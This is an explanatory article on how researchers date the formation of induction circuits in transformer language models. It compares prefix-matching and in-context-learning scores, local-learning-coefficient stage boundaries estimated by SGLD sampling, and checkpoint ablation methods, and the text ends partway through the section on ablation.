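# Dating the formation of induction circuits: learning-coefficient stages compared with ablation and clamping

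## Induction circuits and what it means to date their formation

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in different layers of a transformer that together let the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Language models with at least two layers generally develop one during training. The circuit forms over only a small part of training, so researchers often use it as a test case for studying when a network acquires a skill.

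A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each position in the text has its own vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that position. The head then adds information from the attended positions to the residual stream at the current one. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one training step. Most of what researchers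 know about when a circuit formed comes from running the same test on a long series of checkpoints.

### The circuit at work on one word

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested their models on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, which repeats the name Dursley. Suppose the model splits the name into D|urs|ley, the full name has appeared once, and the text has now reached "D|urs" again. Without an induction circuit, the model has to predict the next token from the general statistics of its training data, which are unlikely to favour "ley".

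At the first "ley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the preceding token, "urs", and copies information about it forward. The residual stream at "ley" now encodes both the current token and the one before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from "urs". This query matches the key at the first "ley", because that key encodes "urs" as the preceding token. The induction head therefore attends to "ley" and copies it to the output, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

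An induction circuit continues [A][B] ... [A] with [B]. It does this for any tokens A and B, so it also works on random token strings that were not in the training data, and most tests of the circuit use such strings.

The circuit needs two layers because a head computes its attention from what the residual stream holds at the two positions it compares, and in the first layer that is only the two tokens themselves. Nothing at "ley" would indicate that "urs" came before it unless an earlier head had already written that there. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, mention a common explanation for why the change is sudden that builds on this: presumably neither head reduces the loss much on its own, so there is little gain until both work.

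### Four scores

Researchers follow the parts of the circuit, and its effect, with four measurements.

The previous-token score is a head's average attention to the token immediately before the current one. Olsson and colleagues computed it on text from the training distribution. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and measured the attention at the last token.

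The prefix-matching score does the same job for induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the cleanest formula. Take a random sequence of $n$ tokens, write it out twice, and let $\alpha(i,j)$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha(i,\; i-n+1).$$

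Position $i-n$ holds the earlier occurrence of the current token, and $i-n+1$ holds the token that followed it. In the Dursley example, attention from $i$ to $i-n+1$ is attention from the second "urs" to the first "ley". Hoogland and colleagues instead describe attention from the second [A] back to the first [A]. Taken literally, this is a different kind of head, which would copy "urs" instead of "ley", so the wording is probably a slip.

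The K-composition score requires no text at all. It compares the weights of two heads and asks how much the later head's keys read from what the earlier head writes. For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ is the matrix that determines what the later head matches, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high score means that the wiring exists. It does not mean that the wiring carries anything useful yet, so this score can move before the attention scores do. It can also miss a circuit altogether: Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second type of induction head in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, which gets its information through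 the queries instead of the keys.

The in-context learning (ICL) score measures the whole model. It is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts:

$$\mathrm{ICL} = L_{500} - L_{50}.$$

Late tokens are easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use, so the ICL score is normally negative, and a drop in the score means that the model gains more from context. If the loss is 3.6 nats at token 50 and 3.2 at token 500 (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), the score is −0.4. The sign is easy to get wrong, partly because Olsson and colleagues reverse the subtraction in one passage of their paper. Hoogland and colleagues caution that a more negative score does not imply a lower loss on late tokens, because the score is a difference. The score could also fall because the model got worse at token 50.

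*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), a study of attention heads in two of the openly released Pythia models, uses a different definition, the loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence minus the loss on the first. A negative value again means that the loss fell, but this version measures only verbatim copying, whereas the loss on the 500th token of real text can fall for many reasons.

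### The phase change

Interest in dating the formation of induction circuits began with Olsson and colleagues, who analysed 34 transformers during training. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without the feed-forward layers (MLPs) found in ordinary transformers. Six were full-scale models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The small models were trained on about 10 billion tokens and have 200 checkpoints each, one every 50 steps. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 each, most at twice the step number of the previous one.

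In every model with more than one layer, the ICL score changed abruptly early in training. Before the change, the extra context reduced the loss by less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards it reduced the loss by about 0.4 nats, and it continued to do so until training ended, in both the two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model. Induction heads, identified by their prefix-matching scores, appeared in the same window. The loss curve also showed a small bump, where the loss fell visibly faster. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues called the episode a phase change and put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 1 to 2 percent of training for large models. For their small models they give 1 to 3 billion tokens.

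The losses on individual tokens fit this account well. During the phase change, the model became much better at predicting the "leys" in a later mention of "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley" and the model now predicted that the pattern would repeat. A general improvement in language modelling would probably not produce that error.

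The co-occurrence shows less about timing than the word "same" suggests. Olsson and colleagues chose the window's boundaries from the slope of the ICL score, so the window dates the ICL score by construction, and their finding is that the head scores move inside it. For the full-scale models, the time resolution is also poor. Four of the six kept a constant number of tokens per step, and their checkpoints near the phase change fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, which leaves only one inside the window. One change could precede the other by a billion tokens undetected. The small models do not have this problem, but their learning rate was still warming up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the early part of their window.

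Olsson and colleagues themselves raise a deeper worry. The model may learn at this point how to combine layers in general, which would produce both the induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. The two would then appear together without one causing the other.

They tested the causal reading by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position $j$ becomes a learned mixture of the keys at $j$ and $j-1$:

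$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $a$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The mixture does the previous-token head's work, so a single layer suffices. With this change a one-layer model did acquire in-context learning, and a two-layer model acquired it earlier than its unmodified counterpart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains why such evidence adds something to ablation, the practice of removing a head and measuring the damage. Ablation in the finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Whether the head's formation is what brought the ability about is a separate claim, and for that one has to look at, or interfere with, training itself. Singh and colleagues later interfered more directly, by clamping parts of the circuit throughout training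 and letting the model learn the rest.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) calls the induction transition "a standard reference point" for claims about abilities that emerge during training, but the number of tokens at which it occurs varies. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* places the sharp part of the change at 1 to 4 billion tokens in Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, while Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work that gives a range of 64 million to 2 billion.

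Aoyama and colleagues trace much of this spread to batch size and context size, which together determine how many tokens the model sees per step. Their fitted law for the step at which induction heads emerge is

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

with batch size $B$, context size $C$ and a constant $T$. Model size made no significant difference. By this law, doubling the batch size brings the emergence forward by about 23 percent when the clock counts steps, and delays it by about 55 percent when the clock counts tokens. "Earlier" and "later" can thus swap places between two runs, depending on the clock. Within a single run at constant batch and context size the two clocks are proportional and the order of events is safe, which is a good reason to compare two dating methods on the same run.

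### Onset, midpoint and completion

Even on one run, with one score and one clock, "when did it form?" has several correct answers, because an abrupt change still takes time. The following numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Let $f(t)$ be the share of the total change in the ICL score that the model has completed by step $t$, and suppose it follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, with its midpoint at step 12,000 and a scale of 1,000 steps:

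$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-12{,}000)/1{,}000}}.$$

Solving for the step at which the share equals $p$ gives

$$t_p = 12{,}000 + 1{,}000\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here, onset means the step at 10 percent and completion means the step at 90 percent. Since $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, they lie about 2,200 steps before and after the midpoint, respectively. A signal from a different method might occur at, say, step 11,000.

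| Moment of the change (illustrative) | Share completed | Step | A signal at step 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 10% | about 9,800 | lags by about 1,200 steps |
| Midpoint | 50% | 12,000 | leads by 1,000 steps |
| Completion | 90% | about 14,200 | leads by about 3,200 steps |

At step 11,000 the change is 27 percent complete. One author could report that the signal comes before the circuit and another that it comes after, without either making an arithmetic error.

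Published methods differ in which point of the rise they date. Aoyama and colleagues fit connected straight lines to the prefix-matching score and take the first bend as the emergence point. On the illustrative curve, a line through the steepest part meets the starting level at step 10,000, so their date is close to an onset. Olsson and colleagues base their window on the steepest slope of a score, and a date taken from that slope falls at the midpoint of such a curve.

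The date also depends on the choice of score. Aoyama and colleagues found that the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose slightly later than its head scores. Accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token is ranked first, so that token can rise from last place to second without changing the accuracy. A model may also have several induction heads. In the small two-layer transformers that Singh and colleagues trained to label images from examples, many second-layer heads came to behave like induction heads, but one clearly did so first and remained the strongest. "The circuit formed" could refer to when that head formed or to when the whole group was in place.

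### Events and stages

The dates so far are all functional, meaning they come from what the heads attend to or what the model predicts. Hoogland and colleagues instead use the geometry of the loss. At many checkpoints, they estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is around a set of weights. They then divide training into stages by placing a boundary wherever the LLC curve is momentarily flat.

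A stage is an interval, so it is most natural to say that a change falls inside it, while each of its boundaries is an event at a single step and can lead or lag another event. Suppose a stage ran from step 9,000 to step 15,000 in the illustrative run. The onset, midpoint and completion would all lie within it, and it would be fair to say that the stage coincides with the formation of the circuit. We would still need the boundaries to judge whether the geometry moved first, and they point in opposite directions. The opening boundary leads the onset by about 800 steps, and the closing boundary lags the completion by about as much.

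Hoogland and colleagues describe their plateaus as brief pauses before and after a rise or fall in degeneracy. A boundary is therefore a point where the LLC is hardly changing, whereas a midpoint is where a score is changing fastest. Even if the LLC and the ICL score moved in perfect step, the boundary that opens the stage would come before the midpoint of the ICL score. Such a lead follows from how the two dates are defined and is not, by itself, evidence of which change came first.

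Determining whether the geometric date leads, lags or coincides with the functional date requires specifying which boundary marks the geometric date, and which score and which moment in its change mark the functional date. The gap between the two dates must also be wider than the spacing of the checkpoints.

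## How the local learning coefficient divides training into stages

The geometric dates come from plotting a model's estimated LLC against the training step. The LLC belongs to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory's central quantity to the neighbourhood of a single trained network and gave a way to estimate it for networks with millions of weights.

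### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose the weights $w^*$ lie at a local minimum, so that no small change to them lowers the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

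and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ plays no further role, and the multiplicity $m$ is 1 in the next two cases, so the logarithm drops out.

For a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$. The exponent of $\epsilon$ in the area is 1, so the LLC is 1.

For the loss $w_1^4 + w_2^4$, the substitution $w_i = \epsilon^{1/4}u_i$ turns the condition into $u_1^4 + u_2^4 \le 1$, a fixed shape with area about 3.7. Each of the two coordinates contributes a factor of $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the original region has area about $3.7\,\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the quartic region's area by only a factor of 10. The quartic minimum is more degenerate and has a lower LLC.

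In sums like these, a weight contributes 1/2 if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss does not depend on it. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that affect the loss. At a minimum of a model with $d$ weights, it cannot exceed $d/2$, which is about 1.7 million for the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues. Making a quadratic minimum steeper does not change the LLC. The loss $100w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has a much steeper minimum than $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, but its low-loss region is an ellipse whose area still shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the LLC is still 1.

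Exact values of the learning coefficient are rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables, and formulas exist for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear in between. For transformers, researchers have only estimates.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

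The estimator of Lau and colleagues perturbs the weights and measures how much the loss goes up:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\,\text{average of } \ell(w) \text{ over sampled nearby weights} \;-\; \ell(w^*)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. Only the product $n\beta$ matters. The sampler visits weights $w$ with a probability proportional to

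$$\exp\!\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The first term favours weights with a low loss, more strongly as $n\beta$ increases. The second term, with localization strength $\gamma$, keeps the sampler near the checkpoint.

That this recovers the LLC follows from the volume law. If the volume grows like $\epsilon^\lambda$, the volume of the weights whose excess loss is close to $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Leaving out localization, the average excess loss is then

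$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon\cdot\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

Nobody can compute the average over millions of weights directly, so Lau and colleagues draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. A chain starts at the checkpoint. At each step it moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, a little back towards the checkpoint, and a little in a random direction:

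$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big) + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta,$$

with step size $\eta$. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with a step size of 0.001, batches of 100 sequences and a localization strength of 100. The curve took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor, whereas training the model had taken about 6. They also reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so that every estimate used the same batches and the same injected noise. This smooths the curve, because much of the random error is then common to neighbouring checkpoints and cancels when one compares them.

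The choice of $n\beta$ matters most for interpreting the estimates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a large value keeps the sampling local and reduces the bias, which shrinks like $1/\ln(n\beta)$, but makes the estimates noisier. Too small a value lets the chain cross into a different basin. Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\ln n$, which would give an $n\beta$ of about 324,000 for a run on 5 million sequences. Hoogland and colleagues found that values this large require such small steps that the chains hardly explore, so they replaced $n$ with the batch size, which gives $100/\ln 100 \approx 21.7$. For a run on 5 million sequences, their sampler's temperature is therefore roughly 15,000 times higher than the theory's default.

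At that temperature, localization does a good deal of the work. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the value that the estimator approaches when the loss is quadratic with curvatures $\mu_i$. In the present notation it is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

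A direction contributes nearly its full 1/2 to the estimate only if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which is 4.6 for the language model's settings. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has a curvature of 2 in both directions, so the estimator would return 0.30 with these settings instead of 1. Doubling that loss would raise the estimate to 0.46, although the LLC itself does not depend on the size of the curvature. The threshold can vary greatly between studies. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used an $n\beta$ of 30 and a localization strength of 0.01 on a different kind of model, which gives a threshold of about 0.0003.

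An estimated LLC is therefore better read as a measure of how much moderate perturbations damage the model than as a literal count of weights. It still differs from curvature. In a second experiment, on a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its context, Hoogland and colleagues found that statistics of the loss's second derivatives missed three of the four boundaries in the LLC curve. This is unsurprising given the formula, since a very steep direction can dominate the total curvature but adds at most 1/2 to the estimate.

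Lau and colleagues say that when a model's true LLC is unknown, LLC estimates are useful for comparing models that share a context. Dating a circuit's formation requires only such comparisons, but the bias in the estimates must stay about the same from one checkpoint to the next, which is harder to satisfy than it sounds.

### The free energy argument for plateaus

The reason for placing boundaries where the curve is flat comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. How much of the posterior lies in a region around a local minimum depends on the region's free energy, for which Watanabe derived the approximation

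$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy gets nearly all of the probability. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the LLC term only like $\ln n$, so with little data a degenerate region can have the lowest free energy despite a higher loss, but a region with lower loss replaces it as $n$ grows.

An invented example shows how abrupt this is. Suppose region A has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.99 and an LLC of 20. Their free energies are equal when $0.01\,n = 10 \ln n$, at about 9,100 examples. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds favour A by about 19,000 to 1 at 8,000 examples and B by about 2,700 to 1 at 10,000. As the number of examples grows, the posterior stays concentrated in A, shifts to B within a short span, and stays there until some third region has a lower free energy. The LLC of the favoured region is constant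 between shifts and jumps at each one, so its plateaus separate the shifts.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that applying this to transformer training is an analogy. A posterior covers all weights at once and can move its mass to a distant region without passing through the weights in between. Gradient descent moves one set of weights in small steps along a path, and there is no proof that it must favor the region with the lowest free energy. The best support that Hoogland and colleagues cite is earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it), in which both Bayesian inference and gradient training went through rapid transitions, visible as sudden changes in the estimated LLC. For larger models, they expect the changes to be more gradual but still separated by pauses.

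The analogy is weakest where the induction circuit starts to form. In the language model's third stage, LM3, both the loss and the LLC fall. A region that is lower in both has lower free energy at every $n$ above 1, so, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, a Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the start. The trade-off between loss and LLC therefore doesn't explain why the move comes at step 6,500. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that fully explaining stages with a falling LLC is an open problem. The plateaus may still be useful markers, but the evidence for that has to come from other changes in the model at those steps.

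### From curve to boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC estimates over training by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve. They then compute the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the step number, because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. They place a stage boundary wherever this slope crosses zero. When a rise in the LLC pauses and then resumes, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it. In that case, they place a boundary where the absolute slope is smallest, if it is below a chosen tolerance.

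The procedure yielded five stages for the language model. The model first learns which token tends to follow which (LM1), then common short sequences (LM2), then the induction circuit (LM3 and LM4). Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LM5. The first four columns of the table are theirs. The last column follows from the estimator's definition, by dividing the change in the LLC by 21.7 and adding the change in the loss. It is approximate because the loss column was measured on held-out test data, while the sampler used a separate set of text.

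| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Implied change in the sampled weights' average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | about 0 |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.26 |

The last column bears on whether the LLC is evidence separate from the loss. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss, so when that loss falls, the LLC rises unless the loss at the perturbed weights falls too. Over LM4 as a whole, the checkpoint's loss fell by 0.40 nats, while the loss at the perturbed weights did not fall. The entire LLC rise of 8.62 is therefore the fall in loss multiplied by 21.7, and its size adds no information beyond the loss. One would expect the loss to fall only at the unperturbed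 weights if the model had learned something useful that moderate perturbations destroy, and an induction circuit could well be such a thing.

In LM3, however, the perturbed weights improved more than the checkpoint did, which the loss curve alone would not have revealed. By the same arithmetic, an LLC plateau is a step at which the checkpoint's loss and the average loss of the sampled weights are changing at the same rate. The loss need not be flat there, and it was still falling between LM2 and LM3.

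### Which boundaries are firm

The list of end points contains five steps, but step 50,000 is simply where training stopped. Of the four real boundaries, the signs in the table show that two are turning points. The LLC rises through LM2, falls through LM3 and rises again through LM4, so step 6,500 is a maximum and step 8,500 a minimum. Their positions do not depend on whether one measures time in steps or in log steps, because

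$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt},$$

and with $t$ positive the two slopes are zero at the same step. Neither boundary needs a tolerance.

The ends of LM1 and LM4 lie between two rises. The curve flattens there without turning around, and the step at which it is flattest does depend on the time scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the slope of the LLC near the end of LM4 were

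$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 3.1\times10^{-4} + 10^{-11}\,(t - 17{,}000)^2$$

per step. This is smallest at step 17,000. In log time the slope is $t$ times as large, and setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

$$3.1\times10^{-4} + 10^{-11}\Big[(t-17{,}000)^2 + 2t\,(t-17{,}000)\Big] = 0,$$

which has a solution at $t = 16{,}000$, where the log-time slope has its local minimum. The boundary has moved by 1,000 steps although the curve is the same. The shift always goes in this direction: at the step where a positive slope is smallest, multiplying by a growing $t$ makes it rise already, so the minimum in log time comes earlier. The tolerance decides whether there is a boundary at all. In the example the log-time slope at step 16,000 is 5.12, so a tolerance of 6 would produce a boundary and a tolerance of 5 would merge the two stages into one.

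In the real run, the LLC rose by about 1 per thousand steps on average during LM4 and by about 0.05 per thousand during LM5. The rise slowed gradually, so LM4 has no sharp end. Step 17,000 is a reasonable boundary, but comparing it with the completion of a circuit score needs a margin of a thousand steps or more. Hoogland and colleagues used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, which they think may have made the plateau at step 900, where LM1 ends, more prominent.

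The other choices can still shift the turning points. Smoothing averages the slopes on either side of a peak, so if the curve climbs more steeply before the peak than it falls afterwards, the smoothed peak comes out late. If the curve falls gently into a trough and climbs more steeply out of it, the smoothed trough comes out early. The average slopes in the table suggest that LM3 starts at such a peak and ends at such a trough, so heavy smoothing would probably shorten the stage from both ends and might erase it. Checkpoint spacing matters less, because LM3 spans 20 of the intervals between the checkpoints used. The training run saved the weights every 10 steps, and most of the analysis used every tenth checkpoint, so those intervals are about 100 steps long.

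### Errors in the curve itself

All this assumes that the LLC estimates are sound. The most basic doubt is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is not at one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) interprets the estimator as an approximation to the true LLC only for weights near a local minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of local volume, objects that the LLC needs an "ad-hoc localizing term" to work elsewhere. Hoogland and colleagues agree that it is surprising the procedure works at all away from minima, but report that their estimates were stable throughout training when localization was strong enough.

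Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what can go wrong. If the loss near the checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature, the chain slides downhill until localization holds it, finds weights that are better than the checkpoint, and the estimator returns

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

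With the language model's settings, the factor multiplying the squared length of the gradient is about 4.7. The estimated learning coefficient falls by 1.57 over LM3, and on a pure slope an increase of 0.33 in the squared length would be enough to produce that fall. Positive curvature along the gradient would weaken the effect, so this is closer to a worst case than an estimate. Still, a fall of this size does not have to come from a change in degeneracy.

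The estimates may still be meaningful, since Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may be returning the LLC of some other loss, one for which the current weights are at a minimum. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) lends this some support with a theorem about replacing the data distribution with a simplified one. If the gradients of the losses on the two distributions barely differ in the region that the chain explores, then with high probability the chain takes nearly the same path under both. A half-trained model might therefore be near a minimum for a simplified kind of text that contains only the patterns it has learned so far. To apply the theorem, someone would have to show that the language model meets its conditions at the checkpoints in question.

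The sampler is a second source of error. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing convergence proofs for SGLD make assumptions that deep linear networks provably violate. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known LLCs. Every sampler's estimates were right on average at some step size, but many chains diverged at those step sizes for plain SGLD, the sampler used for the stage curves. Variants that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also more often ordered pairs of networks correctly by LLC, which is necessary for tracking how the LLC changes over training.

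They found that plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical minima but underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Because this error depends on degeneracy, it changes the shape of the curve and could move a plateau, and so change when a stage appears to begin or end. They also tracked attention heads in a four-layer transformer through training, where the true values are unknown. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves there, while RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, one of the adaptive variants, gave consistent ones. When the step size was too large, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no visible warning.

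Calibration is part of the remedy. Hoogland and colleagues checked for estimates that explode, estimates that have not settled by the end of the chain, and negative estimates, which mean that the chain has moved to weights with lower loss. Their guide to the method recommends choosing the settings at the final checkpoint and then checking them at some earlier ones, because settings that work well late in training can diverge early on. Passing these checks rules out gross failures but does not establish that the chains stay among weights that preserve the model's behavior. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that with standard localization the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, while localization strong enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the localization term. Pythia-1B has a billion weights, about 300 times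 as many as the two-layer model, so the finding may not carry over. However, a total LLC rise of 58 over the run corresponds to 2.7 nats of extra loss under perturbation, which is not small.

Random noise can also hide a turning point. Cai estimated an LLC-like quantity for five small image classifiers, using the variance of the loss instead of its mean. The uncorrected curve fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run. After Cai subtracted the variance that came from evaluating the loss on small random batches, all five curves reached a low in mid-training and then rose. At epoch 40, this batch noise made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected value. It should affect the stage curves less, because the estimator of Lau and colleagues uses the mean, where such noise tends to average out, and the shared seeds help further.

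The stages recur across training runs, which is the strongest evidence that they are not just noise. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model from five seeds, which differed in initial weights and data order, and found LM1 to LM4 in every run. Even the small dip of LM3 appeared each time, which is unlikely to result from random error. In three of the five runs, LM5 split into two further stages. Hoogland and colleagues note that the estimates are noisy late in training and draw no conclusions from divisions within LM5.

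The five runs agree on which stages occur and in what order, but we can't infer from this how far a given boundary moves between seeds. We also can't use it to detect a bias that all five runs share, such as one caused by a gradient that grows and shrinks at the same point in every run. Varying the sampler's settings on the same checkpoints would be a better test for a shared bias. Cai did this with four localization scales, and the trough and later rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and scale. The analogous test for the language model would be to change the localization strength and the temperature and check whether the maximum at step 6,500 and the minimum at step 8,500 stay in place.

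## Dating a circuit by ablation at saved checkpoints

Neither a head's attention scores nor the ICL score shows whether the model's gain from context depends on that head. Ablation tests this directly. A researcher runs a checkpoint on a fixed set of texts, runs it again with one head's output removed, and records the difference. For head $h$ at training step $t$, the effect is

$$E_h(t) = M_t^{\text{without } h} - M_t,$$

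where $M$ is the loss or the ICL score. Removing a working induction head normally raises both, since predictions get worse and the ICL score moves towards zero. Repeating the test at every checkpoint gives a curve for each head, and the head's date is the step at which its curve passes some threshold.

Singh and colleagues regard even a series of checkpoint ablations as correlational evidence about training, because every head was in place while the model trained.

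Knock-out ablation removes a single head. Keep-only ablation removes every head in a layer except one, to see what that head can do alone.

### What to put in the head's place

There are several ways to remove a head, because the later layers still have to read something. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output at position $i$ on text $x$ into an average and a deviation from it:

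$$h_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $\delta_i(x)$. Resample ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines alongside the other two, replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text.

| Method | What later layers receive | What its date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Nothing from the head | Later layers depend on the head's output, including its constant part |
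| Mean ablation | The head's average output | The part that varies with the text matters |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another text | The head carries information about this particular text |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | Nothing from the head, but all attention patterns stay as they were | The head affects the output by some route other than later heads' attention |
| Path patching | The head's output from another run, passed to one chosen component only | That one connection works |

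The date for a single head can depend on the ablation method. If a head writes nearly the same vector whatever the text is, and later layers have adjusted to it, zero ablation would show an effect even though the head carries no information about the context. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the general problem that zeroing even an irrelevant head can push later components into states outside their usual range. Mean ablation mostly avoids this but can have too little effect. In *Thinking Sparks!*, its practical versions often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Resampling an induction head should do more damage than averaging it, because the head then promotes tokens from the wrong text, so the resampling curve would probably cross a fixed threshold sooner.

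In a finished model, it may not matter much whether a head's output is replaced with zeros or with its mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for grade-school maths problems from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on these problems fell by about 41 percent with zeros and 36 percent with means, a difference within the spread between repetitions. There is less reason to expect the two methods to agree early in training, when a head's average output is still changing and has to be recomputed at every checkpoint.

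Pattern-preserving ablation runs the model twice. The first run saves every head's attention pattern. The second sets the chosen head's output to zero but forces all heads to use the saved patterns. In an induction circuit, the induction head therefore attends to the right token even when the previous-token head is ablated, which makes the previous-token head look dispensable. This method can therefore date only the induction head's half of the circuit.

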